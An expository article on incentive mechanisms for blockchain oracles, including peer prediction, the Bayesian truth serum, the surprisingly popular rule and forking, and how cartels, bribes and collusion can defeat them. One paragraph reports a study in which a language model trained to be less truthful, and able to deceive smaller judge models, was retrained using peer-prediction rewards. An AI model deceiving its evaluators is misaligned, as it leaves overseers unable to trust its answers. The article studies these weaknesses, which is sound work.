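The table assumes that the other voter is honest. If all the voters instead agree to report "healthy" without inspecting the field, the oracle still forecasts a 66.4% chance that the next report will be "healthy". It always is, so each voter scores ln 0.664, or −0.41.

| What the voters do | Average score |
|---|---|
| All report honestly | −0.66 |
| All report a failed field | −0.53 |
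| All report a healthy field | −0.41 |

Nobody gains by breaking the agreement, since a voter who reported a failed field when everyone else reported healthy ones would score −0.89. The agreement is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which game theorists call uninformative because the reports no longer depend on what anybody saw. Under majority rewards, unanimous lying paid the same as unanimous honesty. Here it pays more, because identical reports are easier to predict than honest reports on fields that vary, and the voters also don't have to visit the fields.

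Miller and colleagues point out that with three or more raters, each can pay for another's score, so that the payments sum to zero and collusion can't raise the total. That removes the gain in the last table, but colluding voters still save the cost of travel. If the trip costs £6, honest voters each lose £6 on average, while voters who all stay at home break even. Miller and colleagues were unsure whether a smaller group could profit at the expense of honest raters. They suggest choosing the rater to compare with only after the reports are in, watching for suspicious patterns, and occasionally sending an outside expert.

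### Paying for one dissenter

Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings have done the most direct work on this weakness. Their paper *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* uses the example of a plumber who has an 80% chance of being good. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of their customers and bad ones 15%. A website pays a customer only if her review matches another customer's. A matching positive review earns $1.54 and a matching negative one earns $2.62.

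Honest reporting is an equilibrium and earns each customer about $1.40 on average, but if every customer posts a negative review, each earns $2.62. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, explain that any scheme of this kind that compares each yes-or-no report with only one other has a lying equilibrium that pays more than the honest one.

Their solution relies on the fact that even a good plumber sometimes disappoints, so unanimous reviews are less likely to be honest than nearly unanimous ones. They compare each review with at least three others and pay the reviewer when all but one of the others agree. With four customers, a positive reviewer is paid when exactly two of the other three reviews are positive, and a negative reviewer is paid when exactly one is positive. If all the reviews agree, nobody is paid, and anyone who contradicts an otherwise unanimous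 group gets a token amount, such as a cent. The scheme needs at least four people because with fewer there aren't two different near-unanimous results to reward.

For the plumber, their conditions give payments of about $6.29 for a positive review and $12.36 for a negative one. An honest customer earns about $1.82 on average, which is more than before, but honesty is now the only equilibrium in which everybody follows the same rule. The site can pay much less if it only needs honesty to be the best-paid equilibrium, not the only one.

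The condition that everyone follows the same rule matters. Suppose three of the four customers always post positive reviews and the fourth always posts a negative one. Each of the three sees two positive reviews among the others and collects $6.29. The fourth earns a cent, which she would lose by switching. Jurca and Faltings prove that some lying equilibrium like this exists whatever the payments, if people can agree on different roles beforehand. But paying the cent for unanimous reviews instead can make it unattractive. The fourth customer then switches to a positive review to earn the cent, and the other three lose their $6.29. Only honesty and the two unanimous lies remain as equilibria, and the lies pay each customer a cent.

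This defence fails once the four can pay each other. The three liars collect almost $19 in total, whereas four honest customers would collect about $7.30, so the liars can give the fourth a few dollars to stay in her role. Jurca and Faltings accept that no payment rule can stop a coalition that includes everyone and can move money among its members, because it will choose whichever reports earn the most. They thought such transfers impractical for small online rewards, but transfers are easy on a blockchain. Voters who meet on many questions don't need transfers, since they can take turns being the fourth.

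The other limits depend on who talks to whom, and when.

- If people compare notes after seeing the evidence, no rule makes honesty strictly better. A voter who knows that two of the other three will say "positive" faces two fixed payments, and the larger one can't belong to "positive" when she saw good work and to "negative" when she saw bad.
- If one of the four is sure to be honest and the rest can't pay each other, honesty is the only equilibrium for the other three.
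- Honesty can be a dominant strategy for the members of a coalition if the coalition is small enough and everyone else is honest. With more than half the voters in it, no payments achieve this.
- One person who controls several accounts can move money between them freely. Suitable payments still make honesty his best policy, but only if the remaining voters are honest.

An oracle with a cartel problem would most like to relax the assumption about the remaining voters, and the results don't allow it.

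The p+ε bribe also works against these payments. A briber can promise every customer who posts a positive review what she would have earned from a negative one, minus what she did earn, plus a cent. If all four accept, he owes them a cent or two each. If he can check the votes, the same promise works against any payment rule that depends only on the reports.

### Comparing answers across many questions

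We can detect a voter who always says "healthy" by comparing answers across several fields. Her answers match other voters' answers about different fields as often as they match answers about the same field. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh turned this into a payment rule in 2013. Suppose two voters, Ada and Ben, are paid under this rule. Ada earns £1 if they agree about a field they were both asked about, and loses £1 if her answer about a second field equals Ben's answer about a third.

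If both always say "healthy", she earns £1 and loses £1 every time. If both are honest and the regions have the 80% and 30% rates from before, their reports match 63% of the time for fields in the same region and 50.5% of the time for fields in unrelated regions, so she earns 12.5p on average.

Ito and Tanaka (2019), in *Token-Curated Registry with Citation Graph*, use this rule to pay curators who vote on which technical documents, such as academic papers, to add to a list. They describe the rule as strongly truthful, meaning that voters earn more by reporting informatively than in any other realistic equilibrium. This holds for yes-or-no answers when one voter's "yes" makes another's more likely.

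Correlated agreement, introduced by Shnayder and colleagues in 2016, extends the rule to questions with more than two answers. On a five-star scale, a voter who would give four stars is often paired with one who would give five, so requiring an exact match would be too strict. The mechanism counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Its guarantee, called informed truthfulness, is weaker. No strategy earns more than honesty, and reporting without looking earns strictly less, but some lies may earn as much as honesty. For example, if fours and fives count as agreeing with the same answers, a voter who saw a four earns as much by reporting a five.

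Yuqing Kong makes a stronger claim for the determinant method, that honesty is a dominant strategy. With yes-or-no questions, the method needs at least four, split into two batches. For each batch, it counts how often Ada and Ben both said yes (a), both said no (d), or disagreed in either direction (b and c), and computes the determinant ad − bc. Ada's pay is the product of the two determinants. If a batch has two questions and Ada and Ben each answer yes to one and no to the other, the determinant is 1 when their answers match and −1 when they are opposite. It is 0 if either of them gives the same answer twice. Ada can't raise her expected pay by distorting her answers, whatever Ben does, and neither of them needs to know the 80% or the 30%.

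"Dominant" applies here only if the questions are similar and each voter uses one rule to turn evidence into answers for all of them. The table gives Ada's average pay when she and Ben follow the same plan, with a determinant of 1 worth £1.

| What Ada and Ben both do | Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | Kong's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 12.5p | 1.6p |
| Always say "healthy" | 0 | 0 |
| Always report the opposite of what they saw | 12.5p | 1.6p |
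| Say "healthy" for odd-numbered fields and "failed" for even-numbered ones | about 50p | £1 |

The third row shows a weakness of both rules. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) criticize Kong's rule for it in *It Takes Two*, because a voter who reverses every answer is plainly malicious and still earns the maximum. Reversing her answers changes the sign of both determinants, so their product stays the same.

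The last row is worse for an oracle that must resist cartels. (For Kong's rule, it assumes that each batch has one odd and one even field.) Without looking at anything, Ada and Ben earn four times as much as honest voters under one rule and 64 times as much under the other. The rules catch people who always give the same answer, but the payments measure only whether two people share a pattern that varies from question to question, and Ada and Ben both know the odd-and-even pattern. They could do this without meeting, by using any easily checked feature of the question that everybody can see, such as whether its title has an even number of letters.

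### Upshot

*Upshot One* (Emmons and Peluso, 2020) describes an oracle based on Kong's rule, mainly for questions of opinion or judgement that have no official answer. Voters put down a stake and submit sealed answers. The oracle draws three voters at random, with probability proportional to stake, and scores them on the questions all three have answered. It needs at least twice as many shared questions as there are possible answers, so yes-or-no questions must be scored in groups of at least four.

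Emmons and Peluso have the voters identify similar questions by answering questions of the form "is question X similar to question Y?" The mechanism can score these answers too, because questions about similarity are all similar to each other. But this gives a cartel a second way to attack the mechanism, since one misgrouped question breaks the guarantee for its whole group.

The three voters divide a fixed reward according to their scores, as in Truthcoin. Suppose the reward is £30 for four yes-or-no questions and each voter's score is the sum of her results against the other two. Three honest voters get £10 each on average. If two of them use the odd-and-even pattern and the third is honest, Emmons and Peluso's formula gives the two £10.83 each and the honest voter £8.33. The formula keeps the gain from collusion small, but it also keeps the penalty for laziness small. With the harvest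 numbers, a voter who always says "healthy" while the others are honest loses less than 3p of her £10. Using many more questions raises that loss only about fourfold.

A holder with 30% of the stake would get at least two of the three seats about 22% of the time. If he reverses every answer, nobody can tell from the scores, because a reversed ballot scores as well as an honest one. As a last defence outside the scoring, anyone who rejects an answer can split the oracle's token into two versions, and each application chooses which version to follow.

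### What paid workers did

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams tested whether paid online workers would find the honest equilibrium. Players in small groups received private signals and reported them over repeated rounds, under payments like those Jurca and Faltings had designed. The players learned to coordinate on uninformative reports, and the truthful equilibrium did not stand out to them. This happened even in versions where some of the uninformative equilibria were unattractive or no longer existed. When pay didn't depend on other players' reports, most players told the truth.

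The comparison counts against peer prediction, since the payments seem to have taught people to lie who would otherwise have been honest. It is limited evidence about oracles, because the workers gave up nothing by being honest and nobody had a bet on the result. With money at stake, fewer people might be honest without being paid for it. But the players settled on uninformative answers without a coordinator, and oracle designers should expect voters to be at least as good at doing so.

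In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that uninformative equilibria are unavoidable whenever people can coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to observe, as Ada and Ben do with odd and even numbers. They compare peer prediction with a much simpler mechanism, in which a trusted evaluator checks a few randomly chosen answers. A voter whose answer is checked earns a reward only if it agrees with the evaluator's, and everyone else gets a fixed payment. They show that this mechanism gives stronger incentives than a large class of peer-prediction mechanisms while using the evaluator less.

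Suppose looking up a fact costs a voter £1, a guess is right half the time, and the oracle checks one answer in ten and pays £30 if it is right. Looking the fact up raises her chance of being right from 50% to 100%, which is worth £1.50 on average, so she does it. If she also forfeits a £90 deposit for failing a check, a deliberate lie costs her £12 on average. None of these amounts depends on what other voters report, so she has no reason to care whether the true answer will win the vote, and a cartel can offer her only cash.

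A trusted evaluator plays the same role in an oracle as Charles, the tie-breaker in the referendum bet. Checking only a tenth of the questions makes the evaluator cheaper but no harder to bribe. For facts that become common knowledge within a few weeks, however, the oracle might delay some payments and let almost anyone do the checking.

### Planted errors for blockchain verifiers

Zhao and colleagues combine peer prediction with a different kind of check. Their voters are verifiers, paid by a blockchain to confirm that someone else did a long computation correctly, such as training a machine-learning model. If the penalties for cheating work, nobody cheats, so checking never finds a problem and a verifier can save money by reporting "honest" without checking. If all the verifiers do that, cheating becomes safe again. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

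The mechanism therefore plants harmless errors, called flags, so that a diligent verifier has something to find. It then compares each verifier's report with everyone else's, looks up a payment for each pair of reports in a table, and averages the payments. The designers compute the table by linear programming, which finds the best values that satisfy a set of constraints. In this case, honest checking must earn at least a margin δ, and any other behaviour must lose at least δ.

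In the numerical example, half the stages of the computation carry one of two kinds of flag, and each verifier inspects a random half of the stages. The margin, meaning a verifier's expected earnings after costs when the others are honest, is 0.2 times the cost of checking one stage.

| What the verifier does | Expected earnings |
|---|---|
| Checks, finds nothing wrong and says so | +0.22 |
| Checks, finds a flag and reports it | +0.47 |
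| Checks, finds real cheating and reports it | +0.20 |
| Reports "honest" without checking | −0.22 |
| Finds a flag and reports "honest" | −4.53 |

These incentives survive if real cheating is slightly more common than expected, up to 4.5% of cases.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound on collusion. Suppose there are n verifiers and no payment or fine in the table exceeds N. One dishonest verifier can then change another's average score by at most 2N/(n − 1), so honesty remains the best policy while the number of colluding and malicious verifiers is no more than

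δ(n − 1) / 2N.

The largest entry in the example's table is 7.4, which makes the bound about 1.35% of the verifiers. That covers one dishonest verifier among 100, or 13 among 1,000. Raising the margin and the payments together improves the ratio, because the cost of checking stays the same. Still, under a plain majority reward, an honest voter who expects 40 liars among 100 should keep telling the truth, whereas the bound for these payments covers only one liar.

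The proof also assumes that colluders don't pool what they saw. If they do, Zhao and colleagues show that a group can do at least about as well by all submitting the same report, and strictly better under any table that favours agreement. They regard this as fairly harmless because at least one member has done the checking and the rest copy. That is true of colluders who only want to save effort, but a cartel with a bet on the result would choose which report to copy based on its bet.

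### Language models as reporters

The same methods have a newer use in scoring language models' answers when nobody has an answer key. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) rewards a model's answer according to how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. Harmful training had made a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) less truthful, and retraining it on this reward restored most of the lost truthfulness, even though the model computing the reward had only 135 million parameters. A small model used as a judge did worse than guessing once the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap grew. But models trained on the same text may share mistakes, and a shared mistake earns the reward just as the odd-and-even pattern does.

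## The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction works only if the oracle knows how common each finding is, or has many similar questions to compare. In 2004 Drazen Prelec published a method in *Science* that needs neither. Each voter answers the question and predicts how the others will answer, and the method pays most for answers that turn out to be more common than the voters predicted. Prelec called it the Bayesian truth serum because it assumes that people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

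### Scoring an answer and a forecast

Suppose an oracle asks 100 people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Sixty say yes and forecast that 80% of people will say yes. Forty say no and forecast that 60% will say yes.

An answer scores the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by the geometric mean of the shares that people forecast for it. The geometric mean comes from averaging the logarithms of the forecasts and converting back. For yes it is 0.8^0.6 × 0.6^0.4 = 0.713, and for no it is 0.2^0.6 × 0.4^0.4 = 0.264. So

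- yes scores ln(0.60 / 0.713) = −0.17
- no scores ln(0.40 / 0.264) = +0.42

A second score rewards accurate forecasts. If x̄ₖ is the actual share of answer k and yₖ is the share a voter forecast for it, she receives

α Σₖ x̄ₖ ln(yₖ / x̄ₖ),

where α is a weight that the designer chooses. A perfect forecast scores zero and all others score less. With α = 1, these are the totals.

| | Score for the answer | Score for the forecast | Total |
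|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 60 who said yes | −0.17 | −0.10 | −0.28 |
| Each of the 40 who said no | +0.42 | 0 | +0.42 |

The majority loses and the better-informed minority gains. The oracle computed all of this without knowing the capital of Pennsylvania.

### Why a voter expects her own answer to do well

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain the incentive with a survey about cheating on income tax. People who cheat think cheating is more common than honest taxpayers do, and both groups know this. A cheat therefore expects honest taxpayers to pull the average forecast of cheating below his own. Since he trusts his own forecast, he expects "yes, I have cheated" to be more common than the average forecast. An honest taxpayer expects the same of "no".

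*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a model that lets us check this for Philadelphia. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of people would say yes. Since it isn't, 60% do. Voters know both percentages but not which one applies. Suppose they initially think the two cases are equally likely. A voter who believes the answer is yes then forecasts that 78% of people will say yes, and a voter who believes it is no forecasts 66%. These are their expected scores for each answer if everyone else is honest.

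| | Answers yes | Answers no |
|---|---|---|
| She believes yes | +0.02 | −0.33 |
| She believes no | −0.12 | +0.17 |

Honesty is better in both rows. Under a majority reward, the voter who believes no would say yes, because she expects most people to say yes whichever city is the capital. If the oracle pays £100 a point, lying costs a voter who believes yes about £35 and one who believes no almost £30, so a bribe smaller than that loss won't persuade either voter to lie as long as she expects the others to be honest.

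### Testing the assumptions

The proof assumes that voters share a prior (the same beliefs before they see any evidence), that there are many of them, and that each treats her own answer as evidence of what others will say.

Psychologists have good evidence for the last of these. In 1977 Ross, Greene and House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be, and dozens of later studies found the same pattern. Researchers first called this a bias, but Robyn Dawes argued that it is reasonable to learn something from your own answer, even though it is a sample of one.

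The assumption of a shared prior is harder to believe. Weaver and Prelec doubt that people hold beliefs unaffected by their own preferences, and they note that people who give the same answer often make quite different forecasts. They tested whether the method works anyway by asking people which names and terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were made up. In their first experiment, 133 people saw 72 items. Some could earn $25 by finishing in the top third on truth-serum scores, while the rest had a one-in-three chance of winning $25 in a lottery. Half of each group also got 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

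| | Claimed to recognise real items | Claimed to recognise invented items |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 58% | 20% |
| Lottery plus 10 cents a claim | 71% | 42% |
| Truth serum | 57% | 14% |
| Truth serum plus 10 cents a claim | 57% | 14% |

The truth serum cancelled the effect of the 10 cents. This may be partly because participants read in the instructions that the method rewards honesty and came from an MIT professor. But in a later experiment, 27 people saw only what each answer had earned, with no explanation, and they claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. The temptation was also fairly small, since claiming everything would have earned a typical participant $4.17 more, while honesty was worth about $8.33 on average.

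In the second experiment, many people in the truth-serum group still claimed to know some of the made-up items, including the grammatical term "interjunction" (over half) and a third *Sister Act* film (43%). They probably believed their answers, and the method rewards sincerity, but an oracle's answers must also be correct.

The Bayesian truth serum can reward lying when there are few voters. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives a counterexample to Weaver and Prelec's claim that honesty is optimal in expectation even for very small groups. In terms of the wheat harvest, 80% of fields are healthy in a good year and 10% in a bad one, and seven years in ten are good. With three voters, one who finds a healthy field scores −0.45 on average if she reports it and +0.30 if she reports a failed one. In a very large group, she would score +0.19 for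 the truth and −0.24 for the lie. The number of voters needed for honesty to be optimal depends on their beliefs, which the oracle doesn't have access to.

Facts that everybody knows cause a different problem, because the proofs require that some voters could see contrary evidence whatever the truth is. Suppose 100 voters all know that Britain voted to leave the European Union, and each forecasts that 99.9% will say so. If one of them says "remain", her answer gets 1% of the votes, ten times its forecast share, so she scores ln 10, or about 2.3, while everybody else scores slightly below zero. An oracle could prevent this by rejecting forecasts below 1%, but then the liar and the honest voters would all score about zero. By the time of the vote, everybody knows the answer to most questions that contracts depend on.

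### A version for small groups

Witkowski and Parkes designed a robust version that makes honesty an equilibrium for any group of three or more, under the same shared prior. It uses the quadratic scoring rule. Under this rule, a forecaster expects to lose the square of the distance between her forecast and her belief, so she does better with the nearer of two forecasts.

To score Ada, the oracle takes Ben's forecast of the share of healthy fields and raises it if Ada reported a healthy field, or lowers it by the same amount if she reported a failed one. The amount is the distance from Ben's forecast to 0 or 100%, whichever is closer. The oracle then scores the adjusted forecast, called a shadow forecast, against Cleo's answer.

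Suppose Ada found a healthy field and Ben a failed one. In the example above, Ben forecasts 33.9%, so the shadow forecast is 67.8% if Ada tells the truth and 0 if she lies. If Ada knew what Ben had found, she would put the chance that Cleo found a healthy field at 66.4%, and the honest shadow forecast is much closer to that figure. Honesty also gives the closer forecast if Ben's field was healthy, so Ada doesn't need to know what he found to see that honesty is better. Her average score for the answer is 0.79 if she is honest and 0.66 if she lies. A separate score for her own forecast works in the usual way.

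Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so nobody can owe money, unlike in the original. The robust version handles only yes-or-no questions.

A cartel can also get the maximum score of 2 if everybody reports a healthy field and forecasts 100%, while an honest voter with a healthy field expects about 1.61. Witkowski and Parkes accept that such equilibria are unavoidable without some reports that the oracle can trust. With four or more voters, they suggest leaving out one at random, scoring the others, and giving the one left out whatever remains of a fixed budget. Since the total is then constant, no agreement among all the voters can raise their average pay.

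### The surprisingly popular answer

The same two reports can also be used to choose the outcome. Prelec, Seung and McCoy propose choosing the answer that gets more votes than respondents forecast on average. In the Philadelphia example, the average forecast for "yes" is 72% and the actual share is 60%, so the rule correctly chooses "no". They also prove that with ideal respondents the rule always finds the best answer the available evidence allows, and that no method using only votes and confidence ratings can do so.

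They tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where most forecasts were close to an even split and so gave the rule little information. On art, the rule corrected for a shared caution: few people will call an unfamiliar painting expensive, so it in effect accepted a high price once about a quarter of the votes supported it.

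Later tests on sport and elections were less impressive. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, reported that the rule beat every alternative they tried on a season of American football. In a corrigendum, they traced part of that result to a coding error. The rule had correctly predicted 170 of 256 games, not 174, which was slightly worse than a simple majority of the same people. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three more comparisons and registered their plans in advance. The last column shows FiveThirtyEight's statistical forecasts.

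| | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all the students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| The same games, students who did best on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 US elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| The same elections, participants who did best on a politics quiz | 79.5% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

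The rule seems to help a little when the voters know the subject, though Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. Oracle voters answer questions about the past, so the state capitals are probably the better comparison. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, propose a different way of using forecasts about other forecasters and report that it beat existing methods on 500 yes-or-no problems.

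None of these experiments included anyone trying to corrupt the result, and the rule is weakest against such voters. Suppose 90 of 100 voters report that Britain voted to leave, and a bloc of ten reports "remain". The honest voters have heard about the bloc and correctly forecast 10% for "remain", while the bloc forecasts 1%. Because the actual share of 10% exceeds the average forecast of 9.1%, the oracle announces that Britain voted to remain. Honest voters can prevent this only by overestimating the bloc. Even if they forecast 20%, a bloc of 17 that forecasts zero would win, whereas a cartel would need 51 votes under majority rule.

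Prelec and colleagues anticipated dishonestly low forecasts and suggested deterring them with truth-serum payments. This deters a person acting alone, but a bloc's low forecasts also make its members' answers look more surprising. In the example with ten liars, each loses 0.14 points on the forecast and gains 0.23 on the answer. At £100 a point, each liar gains about £8.60 overall, and each honest voter loses about 95p.

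### What collusion can gain

With α = 1, the voters' scores always sum to zero. The answer scores sum to n Σ x̄ₖ ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ), where n is the number of voters and ȳₖ is the geometric mean forecast for answer k, and the forecast scores sum to the negative of that. In the Philadelphia example, 60 voters lose 0.277 points each and 40 gain 0.416 each, so the total lost and the total gained are both 16.6 points.

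So the voters as a group can't gain from the payments by colluding. The same is true of peer prediction when voters pay for each other's scores. The oracle can also raise the value of a point without spending more, provided that voters put down deposits to cover their losses. But if all the voters tell the same lie, they all score zero, so they lose nothing and can still sell the answer to Arthur.

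A group of voters can take money from the rest, as the ten liars did. Such a group profits whenever the other voters don't expect its lies, and there is some evidence that people underestimate how much others exaggerate. Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for a group that was paid 10 cents for each item they claimed to know, without the truth serum. Claiming to know an invented item scored +0.23, and denying it scored +0.08. The lie was surprisingly common because many people had exaggerated and few had expected it.

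The method rewards a double agent in an unusual way. Suppose all 100 voters agree to report "remain" and each forecasts 99.9% for it. If one of them secretly votes "leave", that answer gets 1% of the vote, ten times its forecast share, and she earns 2.3 points. Under Truthcoin's rule she would profit only if the truth won, but here she is rewarded because "leave" got more votes than forecast, even though it lost 99 to 1. A careful coordinator can remove this incentive by telling everyone to forecast 5% for "leave", so that a lone defector scores ln(0.01/0.05), or −1.6. The cartel loses nothing overall because the scores still add up to zero, although each member could gain about 0.05 points by forecasting more accurately than instructed.

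### An oracle that pays for forecasts

Cai, Fragkos and colleagues (2020) designed an oracle along these lines in *A Truth-Inducing Sybil Resistant Decentralized Blockchain Oracle*, and Cai, Irtija and colleagues (2021) analysed it more fully in *Truthful Decentralized Blockchain Oracles*.

1. A customer submits two questions with opposite answers, such as whether Britain voted to leave and whether it voted to remain, together with a reward and a bond.
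2. Each voter puts down a stake, and the oracle assigns her a question at random.
3. She submits a sealed answer and a forecast of the share of voters who will answer "true".
4. The weighted majority decides each question. If both get the same answer, the customer loses the bond, and the voters get their stakes back.
5. Otherwise the oracle scores every voter, and those with the highest scores divide the reward.

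One part of the score compares her forecast with the answer of a randomly chosen voter. The other part is 1 minus the squared distance between her forecast and the geometric mean forecast of the other voters who gave the same answer. A voter who lies about her answer is therefore compared with people whose forecasts differ from hers. Cai and colleagues prove that honesty gives the highest expected score if everyone else is honest.

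The proof concerns scores, but the oracle pays by rank. In one of the paper's examples, either 25% or 75% of voters hold the opinion "true", with equal probability, so a voter who holds it should forecast that 62.5% of voters will answer "true". Suppose only the top tenth get paid and everyone else is honest. If she is honest too, she has about a 10% chance of a reward. If she forecasts 75% instead, her score beats every honest score whenever the voter she is compared with answered "true", which happens 62.5% of the time. She has no reason to change her answer, but the forecasts that everyone's score depends on become unreliable. Paying every voter removes the incentive to exaggerate, but then scores no longer affect pay.

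The oracle discourages people from splitting their stake across many accounts by making the reward share rise faster than the stake. Voting weight, however, rises more slowly than the stake. In the most extreme version, a stake of 16 in one account has a voting weight of 4 and a reward share of 256. If the owner splits it equally across 16 accounts, the total weight is 16 and the total reward share is 16. She loses most of her reward but gains four times the voting power, which may suit someone who cares more about the outcome than the reward.

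Cai and colleagues simulate an attacker facing 30 honest voters who each stake 1. The attacker gains 50 if his preferred answer wins, and the total reward is 10. If 90% of voters disagree with him, splitting his stake is profitable only once he holds more than about 41% of the total. If 55% disagree, splitting is profitable under most of the weightings they tried, and they restore the balance by cutting his gain to 10. They advise making the reward comparable to what an attacker could gain. For Arthur's £1,000 bet, that would mean paying voters around £1,000.

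Random assignment makes it harder for a bloc to control the result. A bloc with half of all voters wins a majority on a panel of ten less than 40% of the time, and one with 30% wins about 5% of the time. The bloc also has to win both questions in the pair. If it wins only one, the oracle cancels the result and returns its stake, so the failed attempt costs the bloc little, but the customer loses the bond.

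The scores themselves don't penalise a bloc when the truth is common knowledge. Suppose ten of 100 voters lie about the referendum and everyone, including the liars, forecasts that 10% will lie. The oracle compares the liars' forecasts only with each other's, so they score almost exactly what the honest voters do. The same rule benefits an honest voter in the minority, who doesn't need to join a cartel for fear that it will win. But she also gives up almost nothing by joining one. Under majority rewards and deposits, a briber has to cover the £21.57 that a voter would lose by backing the wrong side. Here, if he can check the votes, he has to offer her little more than a penny.

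## What restrains a cartel that holds a majority

If one person already owns 51% of the votes, only people outside the vote who know the true answer, such as the oracle's customers, can still punish her for lying. The double-agent incentive and the cost of bribes don't restrain her.

### Two cases with the same votes

Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, imagines two votes. In the first, the truth is B, and 80% of the voters honestly vote for B while 20% lie. In the second, the truth is A, but 80% of the voters are attackers or took a bribe to vote for B. The contract receives the same ballots both times, so any rule that uses only the ballots must treat the two cases alike, as Truthcoin's scoring did with the six voters.

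Forecasts and comparisons across many questions don't help here, because the same majority supplies that data too.

Buterin calls a system objective if a computer can follow it using only the published data and the rules, and subjective if it also needs outside information. Any machine can check the result of an objective system, but a large enough attacker can take the system over, sometimes at no cost. Subjective systems rely on their users. If a vote puts the temperature in San Francisco at four billion degrees, users know that something is wrong, though no program can infer it from the ballots.

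### The fall in the token's price

As with VoteCoins, a lie that everybody notices should lower the price of the voting tokens. Suppose all the tokens together are worth K, the liar owns a share w of them, and the lie cuts their price by a fraction x. She loses money by lying if everything she gains from the false answer, G, satisfies

G < wxK.

The VoteCoins in the earlier example were worth £1 million. An owner of 51% would lose £510,000 if a lie made them worthless, but only £102,000 if it cut the price by a fifth.

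G can be large even if she had no bet when the event took place. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that shares in the losing outcome trade near zero once the truth is clear. An attacker who buys a million of them at 2p each and then makes the oracle declare that outcome true turns £20,000 into £1 million. Liu and colleagues also object to relying on a fall in the token's price to deter her, because the size of the fall has no connection to her profit from the market she attacked, and the bettors she robbed get none of the money she loses.

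Williams and Peterson work out in *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* whether fees alone could make the tokens valuable enough. Suppose bettors stake a total of I in each round, the oracle charges them a fee r, there are n rounds a year, and investors want an annual return y on the tokens. The tokens are then worth rnI/y. If half of them have to vote for a lie, and those become worthless, the loss exceeds everything the liars could steal when

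rnI / 2y > I, or r > 2y / n.

The size of the bets cancels out because larger bets bring in more fees. With a return of 10%, the lowest safe fees are as follows.

| Rounds of betting a year | Lowest safe fee |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 12 | 1.7% |
| 52 | 0.4% |

So a busy betting site could afford to protect itself in this way, but a site that covered one election a year probably couldn't. But the calculation counts only bets that pay the fee, and anyone can set up a bet elsewhere that uses the oracle's answers without paying. If these outside bets total as much as the official ones, the safe fee doubles, and nobody can know their total. Williams and Peterson call this the parasite problem and conjecture that no public oracle can solve it.

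### Letting users choose between two versions

In Buterin's alternative, the oracle splits into two copies, or forks, when voters disagree, so the contract doesn't have to decide which answer is true. Each fork has its own token. One treats A as true and rewards everyone who voted for A, and the other does the same for B. Users then take their next question to whichever fork they trust. The choice shouldn't be hard, because truth-tellers hold more of the tokens in one fork and liars hold more in the other. Buterin admits that this is a clever version of an old-fashioned reputation system.

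Splitting over every disagreement would exhaust the users, so a split serves only as a threat. The oracle first takes an ordinary majority vote that pays P to the winning side. For an hour afterwards, any user can put down a deposit of 50P and raise an alarm, which forces the oracle to split into two copies. That user loses the deposit in the copy that keeps the original result, but gets it back in the other copy with a profit of 50P, which the contract takes from the deposits of those who voted wrongly. A split also raises the stakes for voters, who gain 5P if they were right and lose 10P if they were wrong.

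The table gives a voter's earnings for P = £1, assuming everybody soon abandons the false copy. A voter who "raises the alarm" also votes against the majority.

| | Votes for the truth | Votes for the lie | Raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others tell the truth | £1 | 0 | −£60 |
| Most others tell the truth, and one raises a false alarm | £5 | −£10 | −£35 |
| Most others lie | 0 | £1 | £55 |
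| Most others lie, and one raises the alarm | £5 | −£10 | £30 |

If the other voters are honest, a voter does best by being honest too. If they lie, she earns far more by exposing them than by joining them. Unanimous lying is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and Buterin concludes that honesty is the only one left. To keep the lie from being exposed, a briber would have to pay everyone who might expose it, including people who didn't vote.

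This depends on users who know the answer and follow the true copy. Machines and other contracts can't do that, so Buterin suggests that they follow the copy whose token has the higher market price. An attacker could push up the price of the false token for a while, but he would have to outbid everybody else and would end up with tokens that nobody wants.

Suppose an attacker holds 51% of a token worth £1 million in total, and the oracle splits. Every other holder now has coins in both copies and is happy to sell the ones in the false copy. The attacker may have to buy all of these to keep their price above that of the true coins, which would cost about £490,000. His own coins were worth £510,000, so he can lose at most about £1 million. The attack still pays if Arthur's side of a £10 million box is worth more than that.

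*Get the facts, hard-fork all the things*, by the founder of the oracle service Reality Keys, avoids the choice by proposing a token that can split every day, with one branch for each rival account of the facts. If Arthur and Beatrix use this token to bet on whether Britain voted to remain or leave, the contract pays Beatrix in the branch where it voted to leave and Arthur in the branch where it voted to remain, which hardly anybody uses.

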